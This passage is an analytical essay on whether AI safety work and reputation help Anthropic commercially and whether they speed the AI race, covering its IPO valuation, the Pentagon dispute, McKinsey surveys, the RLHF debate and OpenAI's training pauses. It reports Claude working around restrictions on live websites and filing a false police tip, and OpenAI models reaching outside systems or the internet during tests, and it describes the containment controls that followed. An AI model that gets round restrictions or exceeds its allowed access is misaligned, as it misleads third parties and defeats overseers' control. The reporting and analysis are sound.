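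In *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) likewise attributes Anthropic's advantage to its coding revenue and the cost to customers of switching suppliers. The second advantage may not last. Michael Levine, the finance chief of Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because any rival might leap ahead. InterCapital is more sympathetic to the safety argument, but it too lists coding first among Claude's selling points, with reliability in regulated industries second.

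Investors in the insurer AIUC are betting more directly on trust than shareholders in Anthropic are. Their returns depend on buyers paying for assurance, whereas Anthropic's shareholders can profit from better code even if nobody cares about safety. AIUC initially raised $15 million, far less than investors have put into Anthropic, but a young insurer also needs far less money than a developer of large models, so the difference is weak evidence of how strongly either group believes in its bet.

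Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts tension between the financial progress that shareholders will demand and what business customers care about, including costs and trust. Anthropic has partly protected itself against pressure from shareholders. Its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust without a financial stake can choose a majority of the board. This may reassure customers who worry about the company's motives, but investors who want the highest possible profit may pay less for shares with so little power.

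Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. That valuation doesn't show whether its reputation for safety attracted investors, because a share price combines everything they expect of a company. Safety could have added $300 billion to the $1.45 trillion that came from growth and everything else, or it could have subtracted $300 billion from $2.05 trillion through delays and lost military contracts. The price is consistent with both, and there is no company with identical models and a different reputation to compare it with.

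The change in Anthropic's value is slightly more informative. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in June, so its value rose about 80% in five months. Its public mission and legal status didn't change in that time, while its quarterly revenue grew enormously. Safety could be part of why Anthropic is valuable, but it probably doesn't explain much of that rise.

### Two tests of the reputation

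Anthropic's reputation was publicly tested twice in 2026, first by its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The company objected to using them for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute prompted President Trump's February order to federal agencies and led the Department of War to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", as Nolan recounts. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court still upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

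Losing the Pentagon contract that Kahn described cost Anthropic little directly. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, while Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion. Losing other customers would cost far more. Besides delayed and lost sales, Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and of customers demanding extra protection in their contracts. The company also expects its views to cause trouble with politicians. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

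Customers did not leave in large numbers. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), data from the payments company Ramp showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, two months after the president's order. Ramp's data covers only companies that use its services, but Anthropic's revenue also rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Some customers may still have delayed or cancelled, and new business may have hidden the loss in these figures.

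Whether the refusal won Anthropic customers is unknown. Some buyers may have noticed it, and a company that gives up a contract for its principles makes a more believable promise than one that buys an advertisement. But refusing to build autonomous weapons doesn't make an agent better at business tasks such as processing refunds, and Claude was already gaining on its rivals because of its coding ability. The timing shows only that Anthropic could take an expensive stand and keep growing.

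The second test concerned how the models behave, which matters more directly to businesses that use agents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

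A bank would have good reason to care about an agent that gets round restrictions. But Anthropic published the report on 9 October, after the third quarter had ended, so the quarterly results don't reflect any reaction to it. Rijo points out that Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November left the annualised revenue for the end of October blank. Even a completed figure would combine the effect of the report with the effect of new models. It would be better to compare customers who let Claude act on live systems with those who only use it to draft text, since the first group has far more to fear from such behaviour.

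Investors knew about the report when they bought the shares in November, and it deterred too few of them to prevent a very high price. Customers had a harder judgement to make, because a developer that looks for misbehaviour and publishes what it finds can seem less safe than one that never looks. A bank that left Anthropic over the report might switch to a supplier whose agents do the same things unnoticed.

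## Whether safety work speeds adoption and the race

Anthropic's sales can't show how much of its growth comes from safety, because customers who buy Claude get its safety along with its other qualities. McKinsey's 2026 trust survey looked at the buyers instead. Organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely than others to report an effect on EBIT above 5%, and McKinsey concluded that this spending is "a key enabler of sustained value creation". If that is right, safety work makes AI more profitable, and companies that see this will probably use more AI.

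### Large companies and large safety budgets

Company size could explain the same result. McKinsey's threshold of $25 million in spending on responsible AI is a quarter of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, but only 0.25% for one that takes in $10 billion, so most of the big spenders must be large. Large companies are also ahead with AI in general. In McKinsey's 2026 State of AI survey, 54% of companies with revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of smaller ones. McKinsey mentions no adjustment for size when it presents the link between spending and profit.

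A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80 of 100 large firms spend heavily on responsible AI, and 10 of 100 small firms do. AI raises profits at 40% of the large firms and 10% of the small ones, and the spending itself has no effect.

| | Heavy spenders | Heavy spenders that gain | Other firms | Other firms that gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Large firms** | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
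| **Small firms** | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| **All firms** | 90 | 33 (37%) | 110 | 17 (15%) |

The heavy spenders here do better only because 80 of the 90 are large, but anyone who saw only the bottom row would think that heavy spending more than doubles a firm's chance of success. McKinsey's real figures may not follow this pattern, but size alone could produce a correlation like the one it found. McKinsey could check by comparing heavy and light spenders with similar revenue.

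Even then, companies that invest more in AI would probably also spend more on controlling it, because a company with 200 agents needs more controls than one with two, whether or not the controls produce a return. About 6% of McKinsey's respondents are "high performers", meaning they attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and say it has brought significant value. They are more than twice as likely as others to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI.

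The profits may also come before the safety spending. A company that owes 5% of its $1 billion EBIT to AI has gained $50 million, enough to pay for a $25 million safety programme twice over. High performers reported harm more often in 2025, which fits this explanation. Mitchell (2025), in *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling*, quotes McKinsey's Alexander Sukharevsky, who thinks these companies probably use AI "in mission-critical contexts that require sensitive monitoring". If so, ambitious use produces the profits, the harm and the need for monitoring, and a large safety budget results from successful adoption.

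McKinsey has better evidence for its view than the spending figure. Singla and colleagues tested which of 31 variables best distinguished the high performers in 2025, using a method that allows for overlap between the variables. A defined process for deciding when a person must check a model's output was among the top factors. This is a specific safety practice, and the result is less likely to just reflect well-run companies doing everything well. But the analysis covered organisational practices, not company size, and a successful company may write down its checking rules after it has found uses worth checking.

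### What a buyer gets from safety work

"Safety work" covers activities that affect buyers in very different ways, so a single estimate of its effect on adoption would mean little. Accuracy and security have the most direct effect. For example, a bank employee might settle a refund request for $5, including the cost of the employee's own mistakes, while an AI agent does it for $1 but each wrong refund costs the bank $90. If the agent gets one refund in 20 wrong, errors add an average of $4.50 per request, bringing the total to $5.50, and the bank keeps the employee. At one error in 30, the total falls to $4 and the bank has a reason to automate every refund.

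A modest improvement has changed the decision. Improving further to one error in 90 would cut the total to $2 and please the bank, but it wouldn't add any users in the refunds department. Better accuracy should therefore increase adoption most in tasks where agents are close to worth using, which is also where developers can earn the most by improving them.

Assurance is different because it doesn't change the agent. Insurance can't make the agent that gets one refund in 20 wrong worth using, since an insurer would have to charge at least $4.50 a request to cover the losses. Insurance is more useful against rare disasters. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a fraudster uses the agent to steal $50 million, the average loss is $50,000 a year, but a small bank that couldn't survive the theft might pay $100,000 a year for cover.

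An audit works by changing what the buyer believes. If the bank assumes one error in 20 and an auditor establishes that the true rate is one in 30, the project goes ahead. But an honest audit will stop a project if the bank was too optimistic. Audits therefore raise total adoption only if buyers are, on average, more worried than they should be. The trust survey provides weak evidence that they are. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at roughly 8% while use of AI grew, but worried companies may have had few incidents because they were cautious. The 8% must also leave out many ordinary problems, since just over half of the companies in the 2025 State of AI survey reported some negative consequence.

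An insurer such as AIUC could measure the effect directly by offering free cover to a random half of the companies that are undecided about an agent, then comparing how many in each half buy the agent and what they let it do. Incidents are harder to study because nobody can assign them at random, but a researcher could compare customers who used the affected feature with those who didn't. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes expects failures by agents to show up as legal liability, slower deployments or "damage to enterprise trust". That forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many sales a failure would lose.

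Buyers mostly experience work on catastrophic risk as an inconvenience, such as a refused request or a late release. Its commercial benefit comes from preventing disasters. Nolan reported that Anthropic tells investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even a much smaller disaster could lead governments to restrict every developer's models, so preventing one would protect a great deal of revenue. But a developer with a third of the market would pay the whole cost of its precautions and receive only about a third of the protected revenue, while its rivals would get the rest for free.

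In a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes how these incentives combine. Nobody has a reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what its owner wants. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it is suddenly huge. Krueger imagines an owner who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The owner takes a small personal risk for a large reward, but in a world of eight billion people that risk amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. The refund example is similar. The bank starts using the agent once errors fall to one in 30, and its calculation leaves out harm to anyone else.

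### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most debated case of alignment research becoming a product. A language model first learns to predict text, so it may answer a question with more questions, as if continuing a list. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Buyers notice the result immediately because the model follows their instructions.

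Paul Christiano helped develop the method between 2017 and 2020 as a step towards aligning much more powerful systems. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which became the most successful AI product of its time. If safety research made ChatGPT saleable, it also helped start the rush of investment that followed.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on the people and institutions that use it. A method for making models follow instructions lets companies ship products sooner and build better tools for their own developers, so in his view such advances usually bring powerful AI closer. His argument assumes only ordinary competition for customers, not bad intentions at any company.

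In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method. He thought RLHF had mattered little to developers' revenue so far, since training a model to imitate good answers written by people works nearly as well. He and his colleagues had started before the method was commercially important, and he expected that others would have developed it once it was. He doubted that ChatGPT depended on his work, because the team that built it specialised in reinforcement learning and would have found this method or something equally good. He also saw a drawback to holding back useful techniques, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt when they caught up.

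Critics disputed several of these points in the comments. One replied that imitation was worse than RLHF, and that ChatGPT had done more for AI investment than any other product, so crediting it with $10 billion "isn't that crazy". The other side argued that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. If so, most of the credit for ChatGPT belongs to the years of ordinary capabilities work that produced GPT-3.5.

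The commenters' figures allow a rough estimate. One guessed that total AI investment was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make $10 billion 2% to 5% of it. If RLHF deserved half the credit for ChatGPT, its share would be 1% to 2.5%, and if others would have produced an equivalent a year later, RLHF brought that money forward by a year. That effect is real but small. However, the estimate could be far too low, because a popular product changes what investors expect for years. Anthropic alone has since raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and nobody knows how much of that it could have raised without ChatGPT.

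Christiano argues persuasively that somebody would have done the work eventually. That makes the speed-up smaller, but it also weakens the case for doing such research for the sake of safety, since companies would have paid for it anyway. For any safety work that customers already pay for, one more researcher adds little to either the speed-up or safety. Critch's argument is strongest for work that is useful to developers but that they wouldn't soon have done themselves.

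### Precautions that slow a company down

Holding back a model, by contrast, slows its developer. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that delaying or limiting releases for safety could slow its gains against rivals. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal security tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites, as a reason for caution, preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "critical" level of cyberattack ability.

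A second pause followed within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The news site ai-today.org reports in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

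The pauses may have caused only a modest setback. A developer with a three-month lead that stops for 11 days while its rivals carry on loses about an eighth of that lead. Customers had little to notice, because the pause affected models that weren't yet on sale. Both pauses began in the third quarter, when Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, by Mowshowitz's account. But the full effect would appear only when OpenAI's later models reached the market, so one good quarter doesn't prove that pausing does little to set a developer back.

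The companies' proposals suggest that they expect longer pauses to be expensive. OpenAI argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and it wants shared thresholds at which every developer must show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. It has also promised to press for international agreement on when developers should slow down or halt, and accepts that models might then improve more slowly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. If slowing down brought in enough customers to cover its cost, neither company would need its rivals to join in. Each may exaggerate the cost to look more principled, but Anthropic was writing for investors, and Mowshowitz thinks it played down how much it would give up for safety.

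The race to the top has most to offer in setting shared rules. OpenAI wants the first common check to test how well people can monitor a model. Such a rule would benefit a company that already pays for good monitoring, because its rivals would have to pay for it too. A leading developer can propose the rule and show that it is workable, but rivals and governments have little reason to consult a developer whose models are two years behind. Commercial success therefore gives a careful company influence that it couldn't get from research papers alone.

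However, staying near the front means speeding up the race. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A careful developer following this plan accepts a faster race now in the hope of slowing or steering it later. This is worthwhile only if rules arrive in time and bind everyone, including developers that would rather not take part; otherwise, the plan only speeds up the race.

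Precautions can also speed up development even when no customer is involved. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. With these controls in September, the company might have needed a shorter pause or none. Better containment makes each run safer but also removes a reason to stop, so its net effect on risk depends on whether the company uses the time it saves to train more dangerous models.

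### Customers' money and investors' money

Even if safety work raises sales, the extra revenue may do little to speed up the race at first, because in late October 2026 Anthropic wasn't short of cash to spend on its next model. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was $3.9 billion, on revenue of about $16 billion. If a better reputation for safety had raised that revenue by 10%, the extra $1.6 billion would have been about 1% of the money on hand, before subtracting the cost of the computing power to serve the new customers.

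Over several years, revenue matters much more. The $131 billion covers only about a sixth of the company's roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. Lenders and investors look at sales when they decide how much to provide. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At that ratio, another $1 billion in annual sales would add $26 billion to the company's value, and it could raise $2.6 billion by issuing shares worth a tenth of that increase. Investors don't value companies so mechanically, but the example shows how a small gain in sales can pay for a larger gain in computing power.

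ChatGPT had its effect largely through this second route. People attributed the $10 billion investment cited in the debate over RLHF to the product's success, and investors committed money because they expected future sales. Wider business use could likewise speed up the race by convincing investors that demand will last, even while revenue is small compared with what developers spend.

The effect on the race also depends on where the additional sales come from. If a bank moves its contract from OpenAI to Anthropic, the industry's total revenue doesn't grow, although OpenAI may then spend more to win the bank back. If the bank would otherwise have kept using employees to handle refunds, the industry has more to invest. But when chips and electricity are scarce, part of the extra money goes on higher prices for the same equipment, so it speeds up the race less than it otherwise would.
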